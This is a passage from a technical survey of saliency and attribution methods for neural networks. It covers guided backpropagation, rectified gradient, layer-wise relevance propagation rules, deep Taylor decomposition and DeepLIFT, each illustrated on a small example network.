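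This breaks a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity: if changing one input alone changes the output, that input's attribution should not be zero. A reader of the map can't tell x₂ from an input that the network ignores, even if these methods are only meant to show evidence in favour of the output and x₂ provides none.

### Why the clean pictures resemble the photograph

A more damaging objection comes from Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), who argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the clean pictures from guided backpropagation, and usually those from deconvolution, partly reconstruct the input image whichever class they are supposed to explain.

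The proof concerns a network with one convolutional hidden layer, a ReLU and a layer of class scores. Its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. The network is untrained, so no map of it can show how it recognizes a class.

Each filter in the hidden layer looks at one small patch of the image at a time. The backward pass places a copy of the filter at every patch, multiplied by the signal from the class score, and adds up all the copies. Under guided backpropagation, two things happen at each patch:

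1. Blocking negative signals leaves only multipliers that are positive or zero, with an average of c/√(2π).
2. The forward gate admits only filters that respond positively to the patch, so the admitted filters all point partly in the patch's direction. In every other direction they are random and cancel out.

In symbols, for a filter w and a patch p,

E[w · 1(w·p > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · p/‖p‖

The average admitted filter is therefore a rescaled copy of the patch. With enough filters, the sum at each patch comes close to this average, and the patches together approximate the image. The class doesn't affect the result because the multipliers have the same average for every class.

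Each of the other two rules lacks one of these conditions. The gradient keeps the forward gate, but its multipliers have both signs and average to zero. Deconvolution has positive multipliers, but it has no forward gate to select the filters, so the filters average to zero. Nie and colleagues prove that both methods give random noise in this network.

The number of filters needed grows with the size of the patch. For patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit takes the whole image as input, so the number needed is enormous.

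With max-pooling, deconvolution starts to recover the image too. The largest value in a window usually comes from a unit with an open gate, so the switches act roughly like the forward gates. They don't match the gates exactly, which may explain the texture-like artefacts in deconvolution's pictures. Adding layers changes little if the weights are random, because the signals that reach the first hidden layer are still approximately normal with mean zero.

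The argument is weaker for trained networks. Trained filters respond only to certain patches, such as those containing edges, so the backward pass recovers only part of the image. To explain why the result would still be the same for every class, Nie and colleagues compared two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. The units' incoming weights had nearly identical histograms, so Nie and colleagues inferred that all units in the layer have nearly identical backward maps. But two units can have the same histogram and still attach their large weights to different features. The evidence for trained networks is therefore mainly experimental.

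### Testing the image-recovery account

Nie and colleagues first checked the theory on untrained networks, using a photograph of a tabby cat. With 256 random filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat. Adding max-pooling made the cat appear under deconvolution as well. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise under every rule. Even with a smaller image and 70,000 hidden units, a fully connected network produced a worse guided backpropagation picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

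A test on VGG-16 used 10,000 ImageNet images, with two classes chosen at random for each, and measured the distance between the two classes' maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution, both before and after training.

They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, but the other two hardly did. This result counts against the two modified methods, since a map that explains the classification should change with it. The result is weaker evidence for the gradient, because a noisy map might change under any small disturbance.

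### Rectified gradient

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tried to keep the clean pictures while making them depend on the class. They blame the noise on irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs on the forward pass and then accumulate in the backward signal. Their method, rectified gradient, sets a minimum contribution for each unit:

signal passed on = 1[aⱼ · sⱼ > τ] · sⱼ

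Here aⱼ is the unit's activation and τ is a threshold. At the inputs, the method multiplies the signal by the input and sets negative results to zero.

Kim and colleagues use a linear example to justify thresholding the product of activation and gradient. Suppose the output is a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ plus a constant, and the activations are (3, 2, 1, 0). The largest activation is a₁, which adds only 3 to the output, and the largest gradient is that of a₄, which adds nothing. The largest product belongs to a₂, which adds 20.

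With τ = 0, the method is the same as guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, except that it removes negative values at the end. In the example network at (2, 1), it gives (4, 2), and a higher threshold makes no difference as long as one unit in each layer passes it. At (1, 2), the products are 6 for h₂ and 1 for h₃. A threshold of 0 lets both through and gives (1, 6), but a threshold of 3 in that layer blocks h₃ and gives (2, 4).

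In practice, the threshold is a percentile of the products in each layer. On photographs of a cabbage butterfly, the maps barely changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most of the products were zero. Above the 95th, the maps mainly highlighted the spots on the wings.

Kim and colleagues tested the rankings on CIFAR-10 by replacing pixels with a constant and retraining the classifier. When they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels, rectified gradient had the best score for lost accuracy at 0.338, compared with 0.393 for DeepLIFT, 0.427 for guided backpropagation and 0.444 for a random ranking. When they replaced the highest-ranked pixels, rectified gradient scored 0.539, barely ahead of gradient times input at 0.541. Lower is better for both scores.

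They also argue that the image-recovery analysis does not apply to their method, because the product of activation and signal is not normally distributed and the threshold varies between layers. That shows only that the proof does not cover their method. In their version of the altered-image test, some rectified gradient maps changed greatly and others hardly at all.

Later work was less favourable to rectified gradient. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, found that passing back only positive signals makes maps insensitive to the predicted output, and they include rectified gradient in this criticism. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested rectified gradient at the recommended 98th percentile and found that its maps, like those of guided backpropagation and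 deconvolution, did not depend on the weights of the later layers.

### What the methods are still used for

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know what activates a unit, not why the network chose a class. In one case, nine image patches that strongly activated the same feature map seemed to have little in common, but deconvolution showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background. For a few photographs, they checked the deconvolution results independently by sliding a grey square over the image. Activity in the feature map they were examining dropped sharply when the square covered the region that deconvolution had highlighted.

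The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve an earlier network design. Its second-layer pictures contained artefacts from coarse sampling, so Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first layer's filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and moved them in steps of two pixels instead of four. The artefacts disappeared and classification improved.

More recently, the photo-orientation study used a variant of guided backpropagation to show which pixels supported its network's output. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) groups guided backpropagation with gradient-based maps, which it still considers useful for rapid inspection and debugging because they need only a few backward passes.

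An attribution map that looks right is weak evidence for stronger claims about the model. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a map largely insensitive to a model's parameters cannot by itself support strong claims about that model's reasoning. *Playing the Network Backward* adds that people now use attributions to correct and steer models, so misleading changes to the gradient could make those procedures fail too.

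## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, requires the attributions to add up to the network's output. In guided backpropagation and related methods, the size of a pixel's attribution has no fixed meaning. On the example network, their attributions add up to 6 or 0, although the output is 5. LRP starts with the output and redistributes it backward from each layer to the one below, keeping the total fixed. Each unit's share is its relevance.

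### Why conserve the output

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) treat an image classifier's output as a measure of how much of an object the network has detected, with zero meaning that the object is absent. A pixel's relevance is its part of that amount, so the relevances should add up to the output. They call a relevance map with this property conservative. They would also like every relevance to be zero or positive, which assumes that no pixel is evidence against the object. If a map has both properties, an output of zero gives a blank map rather than positive and negative values that cancel.

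The second property is harder to accept than the first because h₁ lowers g₁ in the example network, and a map without negative values cannot show this.

Conservation also rules out few maps. Montavon and colleagues point out that a map could spread the output evenly over all pixels, or give all of it to the first pixel, and still have both properties. Requiring conservation at every layer doesn't exclude the even spread. If each unit in the example network split its relevance equally among the units below, every layer would total 5 and the inputs would get (2.5, 2.5), whatever the weights were. The map's meaning therefore has to come from the backward rule, the formula for splitting a unit's relevance. Montavon and colleagues concede that the early choices of rule were mainly heuristic.

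### One backward step

Write zᵢⱼ = aᵢWᵢⱼ for the contribution of unit i to the pre-activation of unit j. Without a bias, these contributions add up to zⱼ. The basic rule, also known as LRP-0, splits relevance in the same proportions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where the sum runs over the open units j that unit i feeds. A closed unit outputs zero, so it receives no relevance and has none to pass on.

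These are the plain fractions used earlier on the example network. At (2, 1), they split g₁'s relevance of 5 into −1 for h₁ and 6 for h₂.

One layer down, the −1 splits into −2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and the 6 splits into 4 and 2. The attributions are therefore −2 + 4 = 2 for x₁ and 1 + 2 = 3 for x₂. The total stays at 5 because the fractions at each open unit sum to 1.

### The basic rule is gradient times input

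The result (2, 3) matches that of gradient times input because the two methods agree in every ReLU network. Shrikumar and colleagues noticed this in 2016, and the proof works down the layers.

Let dⱼ be the derivative of the output with respect to the value aⱼ of unit j. The claim is that Rⱼ = aⱼdⱼ in every layer.

1. In the last hidden layer, the relevance of a unit is its value times its output weight. The output weight is the derivative, so the claim holds there.
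2. Suppose that it holds in some layer. An open unit j in that layer has aⱼ = zⱼ, so what it sends to unit i is (aᵢWᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼdⱼ = aᵢWᵢⱼdⱼ. The pre-activation cancels. A closed unit sends nothing.
3. Adding over the open units gives Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼdⱼ. By the chain rule, that sum is the derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ, because closed units drop out of the derivative too. So Rᵢ = aᵢdᵢ, and the claim holds one layer further down.

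At the inputs, the claim reads Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ, which is gradient times input.

The proof also covers biases. If zⱼ includes a bias bⱼ, the bias receives the fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of the relevance, which equals bⱼdⱼ, the corresponding bias term in the full-gradient decomposition. The basic rule therefore gives the same values as gradient times input, but interprets them as a quantity distributed unit by unit. Anything distinctive about LRP must come from its other rules.

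### Four other rules

The other common rules change the fractions. In the table, a superscript plus denotes the positive part of a number, and a superscript minus denotes the size of the negative part, so zᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ⁺ − zᵢⱼ⁻. The sums run over all units k that feed unit j.

| Rule | Fraction of Rⱼ that goes to unit i |
|---|---|
| Basic | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ |
| ε | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) |
| γ | aᵢ(Wᵢⱼ + γWᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(Wₖⱼ + γWₖⱼ⁺) |
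| z⁺ | zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ |
| αβ, with α − β = 1 | α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻ |

On the example network at (2, 1), they give:

| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Total at the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| ε = 1 | −0.83 | 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| γ = 1 | −0.45 | 5.45 | 3.03 | 1.97 | 5 |
| z⁺ | 0 | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | −5 | 10 | 3.33 | 11.67 | 15 |

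When a unit receives large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel, the denominator is small and the unit's fractions are very large. The ε rule shrinks them by adding a positive constant ε to the denominator. In terms of the proof above, each open gate now has the value zⱼ/(zⱼ + ε) instead of 1. With ε = 1, the gate of h₁ falls to 1/2, that of h₂ to 3/4 and that of g₁ to 5/6. Barely active units lose most of the relevance they would have passed on, and the total drops from 5 to 3.33. An ε this large is only for illustration, but any positive ε loses some relevance.

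The γ rule reduces the weight of negative contributions without removing them. When the incoming values are not negative, as after a ReLU, it multiplies the positive contributions by 1 + γ and then rescales all the contributions to fractions that sum to 1. With γ = 1, the contributions −1 and 6 to g₁ become −1 and 12, so h₁ gets −5/11 of a unit and h₂ gets 60/11. Setting γ to zero gives the basic rule. On the example network, the choice of γ determines which input ranks first, with x₁ overtaking x₂ when γ passes about 0.21.

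As γ approaches infinity, the rule becomes the z⁺ rule, which drops negative contributions. It gives all of g₁'s relevance to h₂, which splits it 2 to 1 between the inputs. The two active paths with only positive weights contribute 4 and 2, the same numbers that guided backpropagation times the input gave, for a total of 6. The z⁺ rule multiplies them by 5/6, the fraction of g₁'s positive input that remains after h₁ reduces it. This restores the total of 5, but the ranking of the inputs is still the reverse of the basic rule's. Like guided backpropagation, the z⁺ rule leaves out the path on which x₂ raises the output by lowering h₁.

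The αβ rule keeps both positive and negative contributions but normalizes them separately. With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive contributors to a unit share twice its relevance, and the negative contributors share −1 times its relevance. This works as intended at g₁, where h₂ gets 10 and h₁ gets −5, for a sum of 5.

Conservation fails at h₂ because both contributions to it are positive, so no negative contributor takes the −10 that should offset the doubled share. The unit receives 10 and passes on 20, and the total at the inputs is 15. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, point out that α − β = 1 guarantees conservation only if every unit receives contributions of both signs, an assumption the LRP literature leaves implicit. In their small example, an output of 6 likewise grows to an input total of 18.

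They repair the rule by giving such a unit's relevance, undoubled, to whichever contributors it has. In the example network, h₂ then passes on 10, and the attributions become −3.33 for x₁ and 8.33 for x₂. These add up to 5, so conservation is restored. That was worth doing, but the attributions are still hard to interpret, because x₁ now looks like evidence against the output even though raising x₁ raises the output and removing it lowers the output.

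### Biases and gates that flip

The effect of a bias depends on the rule. In the earlier variant, where g₁ has a bias of −1 and the output is 4, the basic rule assigns (2, 3) to the inputs and −1 to the bias. The z⁺ rule leaves out the bias because it is negative, and assigns the whole output to the inputs as (2.67, 1.33). A positive bias would receive a share under both rules. Some implementations leave biases out of the denominators so that the inputs always receive all the relevance. The basic rule would then give (1.6, 2.4), which no longer equals gradient times input.

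Gibaru and Nyiri measured these shares in VGG-16 on 200 photographs. On average, the basic rule attributed 92% of the class score to the biases, and the z⁺ rule attributed 16%. Grabska-Barwińska found that VGG-16 still works with all its biases set to zero, so the 92% figure does not mean that the classifier relies mostly on them. Half of the relevance in the basic rule's maps was negative, so the pixel values largely cancelled when summed, which left most of the score to the biases.

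A better argument for the z⁺ rule is that its attributions change smoothly when a ReLU's gate flips. In the example network, g₂ opens when x₂ exceeds 3x₁. As the input crosses that threshold near (1, 3), the coefficients change and the basic rule's attributions jump from (1, 9) to (−2, 12), although the output stays close to 10. The z⁺ rule gives (2, 8) on both sides because a unit that has only just opened has almost no relevance to pass on. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that this holds generally for ReLU gates, though every rule's attributions can still jump when a different unit becomes the maximum in a max-pooling window. In VGG-16, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the basic rule's maps by 1.5%, and the maps of the other rules they tested by 0.06% to 0.11%.

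### Mixing rules by layer

Users can apply different rules to different layers, and often do. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) reports that Montavon and colleagues first recommended the z⁺ rule for every layer except the first. In their 2019 overview of LRP, Montavon and colleagues instead recommended combining the basic, ε and γ rules. Their reasons concerned how entangled a layer's activations are, how much spurious variation its gradient has, and how widely the relevance should spread.

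Another popular mixture, from Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020), uses the z⁺ rule for convolutional layers and the basic rule for the fully connected layers above them. Using the z⁺ rule in every layer makes the maps for different classes look much alike. The mixture is meant to avoid this, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that it does. Sixt and Landgraf object that the mixture still leaves the maps insensitive to the later convolutional layers.

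We can apply the same idea to the example network by using the basic rule for the step from g₁ and the z⁺ rule for the step to the inputs. The first step gives −1 to h₁ and 6 to h₂. In the second step, x₁ receives all of the −1 because it is the only positive contributor to h₁, while the 6 from h₂ splits into 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The result is (3, 2), the reverse of the basic rule's (2, 3), with the same total.

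So the user can move relevance from one input to another by choosing rules, and checking conservation will never reveal a bad choice. The 2019 overview accepts that the choice involves judgment and advises users to study the layers and to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable". That is reasonable advice for making a readable picture, but if the attributions are supposed to establish what the network relied on, the choice of rule needs a justification other than readability.

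### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition to provide one. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and gradient at a nearby point. They expand the output around a root point x̃, an input at which the output is zero:

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Each term of the sum is the relevance of one input. Ideally, the root is the same photograph without the object. In one illustration, the root is a street scene with only the building blurred, so only the building's pixels in the original photograph differ from the root and can receive relevance.

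For a deep network, such a root is hard to find because the search is slow and can get stuck. A root may also be so close to the photograph that the difference means nothing to a person, as with the imperceptible changes that make a classifier label a panda as a fur hat. Deep networks also have noisy gradients. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand the relevance of each unit separately, as a function of the values that feed it.

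If a unit's relevance equals its activation, the roots are the points where its pre-activation is zero. These fill an entire plane (or its equivalent in higher dimensions), so some further choice is necessary. One can start from the actual values a and move in a straight line along some direction v until the pre-activation reaches zero. The expansion then gives

Rᵢ = (Wᵢⱼvᵢ / Σₖ Wₖⱼvₖ) · Rⱼ

Every direction therefore corresponds to a backward rule. For g₁, which receives (1, 3, 0) through the weights (−1, 2, 1), the options are:

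| Direction of the search | Rule | Root (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Relevance of h₁, h₂, h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink all values in proportion | Basic | (0, 0, 0) | −1, 6, 0 |
| Shrink values with positive weights twice as fast | γ = 1 | (0.55, 0.27, 0) | −0.45, 5.45, 0 |
| Shrink only values with positive weights | z⁺ | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0, 5, 0 |
| Take the shortest way to a root | w² | (1.83, 1.33, −0.83) | 0.83, 3.33, 0.83 |

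The nearest root has h₃ = −0.83, which no ReLU can output, and using it gives relevance to a closed unit. The z⁺ rule always gives a root without negative values, which is the theory's argument for using it in layers that follow a ReLU. For inputs that can take any real value, Montavon and colleagues suggested the w² rule, which splits relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Using it for the last step gives the example inputs relevances of (2.5, 2.5). But the range of allowed values doesn't determine a single root, as Sixt and Landgraf point out. In the table, the basic rule and the γ rule also have roots without negative values.

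In lower layers, a unit's relevance no longer equals its activation. The theory assumes that the relevance is the activation times a positive constant. The constant then cancels from the formula, so the same rules apply in every layer.

In the example network, that assumption reverses the ranking of the two inputs. Under the z⁺ rule, h₂ receives all of g₁'s relevance, which equals x₁ + 3x₂ for inputs near (2, 1). The theory approximates this function as a constant times h₂, namely 5/3 · (x₁ + x₂). Both expressions equal 5 at (2, 1). Splitting the approximation into its terms gives (3.33, 1.67), the z⁺ result. Expanding the true relevance function at the origin instead gives (2, 3), the same as gradient times input.

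### Where the roots have to lie

Sixt and Landgraf examine the general theory, before any such approximation. They first note that the expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, because the gradient can be completely different outside it. They then prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't relax this condition, since the admissible region at each layer is no larger than the linear region of the part of the network above it.

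This weakens one reason for going layer by layer, which was to avoid roots too close to the input. Linear regions in deep networks are often tiny. In the example network, the output on the region around (2, 1) is zero only at the region's corner, the origin. The origin is therefore the only root available for the network as a whole, and expanding there gives gradient times input.

The z⁺ rule's root for g₁, (1, 0.5, 0), fails the condition. The pre-activation of g₂ there is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so g₂ is open, although it is closed for the actual input. The expansion of g₁ alone is still valid because g₁ is linear between the input and the root, but the output as a whole is not.

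Sixt and Landgraf measured how often this happens in a random, untrained network with ten inputs and three layers of ten units. They computed the root points explicitly for 1,000 random inputs and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the actual values. The two gradients always match if the root is in the right region, but they can also match if it isn't. For the γ rule with γ = 1, they matched in 38.7% of cases, so the share of roots in the right region could be even lower. In 13.85% of cases, the root had the same output as the original input, so moving to it had removed nothing that could explain the output. The other rules also had match rates below 100%.

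One small random network provides little evidence of how often the problem occurs in trained classifiers, but a single counterexample is enough to show that roots aren't guaranteed to lie where the theory requires them to be. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

Montavon and colleagues had also suggested keeping all biases at zero or below so that the origin would always be a root. The output at the origin is then zero, but if every bias is −1, all the gates are closed there and the gradient is zero, so the origin is in a different region from any input with a positive output.

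### Constant roots and moving roots

If all the roots lie in the right region, the theory's result depends on whether they change with the input.

If they stay fixed for small changes of the input, Sixt and Landgraf prove that the whole recursion collapses to

R(x) = R(x̃) + gradient × (x − x̃)

with the multiplication done separately for each input. For a root at the origin, where the relevance is zero, that is gradient times input. Choosing one fixed root per linear region would be a natural and efficient way to apply the theory. It would also lead straight back to the gradient, whose noisiness was a reason for developing the theory.

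If the roots move with the input, the theory puts almost no constraints on the result. Propagating relevance down one layer requires differentiating the relevance function of the layer above. That function contains the root, so its derivative contains the rate at which the root moves. The theory restricts where a root may lie but not how fast it may move, so one can choose the rate to produce whatever attributions one wants. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that "a theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient".

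They also considered replacing the ReLU with a smooth function, which would remove the boundaries between regions. Each expansion would then add another order of derivatives, so a network with n layers would need n-th derivatives. It is unclear how these would behave.

This removes an argument for trusting the z⁺ rule's attributions, but does not prove that they are bad. A user can still choose the rule for its stability or because it does well in tests, but cannot claim that it follows from Taylor's theorem. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026), which Montavon co-wrote, still describes LRP as mathematically justified by deep Taylor decomposition. The paper's own theory, like two others from 2026, does not use root points.

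### A game with two players

*Playing the Network Backward* describes the backward pass as a game. Two players move from the output toward the inputs, one layer per round. The player whose turn it is can stop at the current unit or continue. If they continue, they move to a random unit in the layer below, chosen with probability proportional to the size of the connecting weight. If the weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. The value of an input is the payoff for reaching it. The optimal strategy is to stop at closed units and continue at open ones.

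The attributions come from counting visits to each input, weighted by the sizes of the weights along the path. By the first theorem, the gradient for an input is the weighted number of visits on the first player's turn minus the weighted number on the opponent's turn. In the example network, x₁ gets 2 on the first player's turn from the path through h₂, and 1 on the opponent's turn from the path through h₁, where one negative weight switches the turn. The difference is 1, which is the correct gradient. Both paths to x₂ end on the first player's turn, since the one through h₁ contains two negative weights, so they give 2 + 1 = 3.

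In a second version, the players choose the next unit themselves and receive a reward for spreading their choices. A temperature parameter sets the size of this reward. At a temperature of 1, the best strategy is to choose each unit with probability proportional to its contribution, and by the second theorem, the weighted visits then reproduce the αβ rule. The parameters α and β weight the positive and negative routes, and ε becomes the reward for leaving the game early. Deep Taylor decomposition had covered only the special case α = 1, β = 0, which is the z⁺ rule.

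The game also leads to new rules. For example, at a temperature of 0.5, the players choose in proportion to squared contributions, so h₂ would split its relevance between the inputs 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

The theorems show that gradients and the αβ rule have a common description, but they give no reason to prefer either one. The αβ theorem reproduces the rule as programmers implement it, so for very small ε it also reproduces the total of 15 on the example network. The researchers call their results "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities", and add that a network's architecture does not determine which game to play.

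### Relevance as a transport problem

Gibaru and Nyiri treat relevance as a flow through the network. At every hidden unit, the amount flowing in must equal the amount flowing out, and the total flow must equal the network's output. Many flows satisfy these constraints, so they take a reference value for each connection from the forward pass and choose the flow whose splits at each unit differ least from the reference. They measure the difference with relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another.

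They prove that exactly one flow minimizes the difference, and that this flow is the backward recursion with its fractions taken from the reference. Using the signed contributions as the reference gives the basic rule, and using only the positive contributions gives the z⁺ rule. A weighted combination of the positive and negative contributions gives the αβ rule, with the repair described earlier for units that lack one sign.

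The optimization adds little to this classification because the smallest possible difference is always zero. Any reference with nonzero totals provides fractions that sum to 1 at each unit, and splitting the flow by those fractions conserves it, so matching the reference never conflicts with conservation. The result therefore depends on the choice of reference, and Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem does not select one or guarantee that the result is faithful to the network.

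They also derive a rule that compares the amounts on individual connections with the reference, not just the proportions at each unit, so the optimization affects the result. Suppose one input feeds two hidden units with contributions of 1 each, and these units contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. LRP divides the output using only the last layer's contributions, so it sends 4 through the first unit. The new rule balances the contributions in both layers and sends 10/3.

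The drawback of the new rule is that its result depends on how the network is parameterized. Multiplying the first unit's value by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the output unchanged for every input. The z⁺ rule still sends a relevance of 4 through that unit, but the new rule now sends 30/7.

### Relevance as a measure on paths

Xiong and colleagues assign a relevance score to every path from an input to the output. They require only that the scores add up to 1 and that the relevance of a set of paths is the sum of its members' scores. These are the laws of probability, except that the scores may be negative. The relevance of a path is the product of the fractions along it.

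On the example network, the basic rule gives the four active paths relevances of −0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, which are their contributions of −2, 4, 1 and 2 divided by the output. The z⁺ rule gives the two paths through h₂ relevances of 2/3 and 1/3, and gives the other two zero.

The paths also give the relevance of any group of units. Under the basic rule, the paths through h₁ add up to −0.2, which is the relevance of that unit. The paths through both x₁ and h₁ add up to −0.4, which a map of the inputs alone would not show. Two thirds of the relevance passing through h₂ comes from x₁. Xiong and colleagues prove that a single backward pass can compute any such quantity. Conversely, every LRP method whose fractions sum to 1 computes the relevance of some set of units in this sense.

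The proof gives a precise meaning to numbers that earlier papers had defined only by the procedure for computing them. It also makes relevances comparable between layers, since each layer totals 1. But the fractions are an input to the theory, and they can come from any rule that assigns each unit terms with a positive sum. The terms are then rescaled to sum to 1. Xiong and colleagues mostly use the γ rule. They class the αβ rule with β = α − 1 as already normalized, but that holds only where a unit receives contributions of both signs. At h₂ in the example network, for instance, the fractions sum to 2.

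## Measuring contributions against a reference input

The backward rules described so far use the network's state for one input, and most of them pass nothing back through a closed gate. Another approach treats each contribution as part of the difference between the output for the input being explained and the output for a reference input, such as a black image. If a gate is open for one and closed for the other, it accounts for some of that difference, and the input features that switched it should get a share. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this approach by noting that when people blame something for an outcome, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it.

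### Saturation

The standard example comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Their network is a two-input version of the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) discussed earlier:

h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), y = 1 − h

The output rises from 0 with i₁ + i₂ and saturates at 1. At (1, 1), the pre-activation of h is −1, so its gate is closed and the gradient is zero for both inputs. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, because the other keeps the gate closed. Gradient times input and removing one input at a time therefore both give contributions of (0, 0), even though removing both inputs would reduce the output to 0.

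Gradient times input also jumps when a ReLU gate opens. For the function ReLU(x − 10), it assigns x a contribution of 0 when x is just below 10. At x = 10 + ε, where ε is small and positive, it assigns 10 + ε to x and −10 to the bias, although the output has risen only by ε.

It is less clear how often saturation matters in practice. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an earlier paper by Sundararajan and colleagues, looks for saturation by scaling inputs from zero to their full size. In a language model, almost all of the 20 prediction scores they plotted had gone flat by the time the inputs reached full size. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, the output was flat only over the last tenth of the range. The language model was an LSTM, a type of network built from functions that saturate by design, so it is weak evidence about ReLU networks.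 On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that a method designed to handle saturation did about as well as gradient times input, and concluded that saturation is uncommon there.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with ratios of differences. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the reference input and on the actual input, and record every unit's value both times. Write Δ for the difference between the two values.
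2. Give each connection a multiplier, which is the contribution to a unit's change divided by the change in whatever feeds it. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU, the Rescale rule uses the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its pre-activation.
3. Combine the multipliers backward through the layers with a chain rule: m(x → y) = Σⱼ m(x → j) · m(j → y), summed over the units j between x and y.
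4. Multiply each input's total multiplier by Δx.

A multiplier is like a derivative, but it is calculated over the whole step from the reference to the input. If that step is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number. The contributions add up to Δy, so completeness holds relative to the reference.

In the saturated network, when the inputs change from the zero reference to (1, 1), the pre-activation of h falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore (−1)/(−2) = 1/2, even though its gate is closed at (1, 1). Each input's contribution is (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) × 1 = 1/2.

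The table shows the values DeepLIFT computes with a zero reference for the biased version of the example network, in which g₁ has a bias of −1 and the output at (2, 1) is 4.

| Unit | Pre-activation, reference → input | Output, reference → input | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 1 |
| h₃ | 0 → −1 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| g₁ | −1 → 4 | 0 → 4 | 0.8 |
| g₂ | 0 → −2 | 0 → 0 | 0 |

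Propagating the multiplier of 0.8 at g₁ backward gives −0.8 for h₁ and 1.6 for h₂. The total multipliers are then −0.8 + 1.6 = 0.8 for x₁ and 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4 for x₂, so the attributions are (1.6, 2.4), which sum to 4.

Gradient times input gave (2, 3) for the inputs and −1 for the bias. DeepLIFT never attributes anything to a bias, because a bias is the same in both runs. Here the bias instead lowers both inputs' attributions by a fifth, to (1.6, 2.4). The basic relevance rule gave the same values when its denominators excluded biases. DeepLIFT's formula and that version of the relevance rule coincide whenever every hidden unit outputs zero at the reference.

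### Counting what a closed gate held back

The Rescale rule still ignores the influence of an input that keeps a unit inactive. The unit h₃ outputs 0 both at the reference and at (2, 1), so its multiplier is 0 and it passes no contribution back to the inputs. But x₂ raised h₃'s pre-activation by 1 while x₁ lowered it by 2, so h₃ would have been active without x₁.

Shrikumar and colleagues' second rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive part Δ⁺ of a pre-activation's change from the negative part Δ⁻. It measures the effect of each part on the ReLU's output twice, once without the other part and once with it, and takes the average. If f is the ReLU and z⁰ the pre-activation at the reference, the effect of the positive part is

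½ [f(z⁰ + Δ⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + Δ⁻ + Δ⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δ⁻)]

and the formula for the negative part swaps Δ⁺ and Δ⁻. For h₃, adding the +1 from x₂ raises the output by 1 if x₁ is absent and by 0 if it is present, so the positive part gets 1/2. By the same reasoning, the negative part gets −1/2. The two cancel, as they must, since h₃ outputs 0 either way. But x₁ now has a number for its role in keeping the gate closed.

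Shrikumar and colleagues developed the RevealCancel rule for cases like min(i₁, i₂), which a network can compute as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). With a zero reference, the Rescale rule, gradient times input and integrated gradients all attribute the whole output to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because both inputs have to be large for the minimum to be large. RevealCancel instead attributes half of the output to each input.

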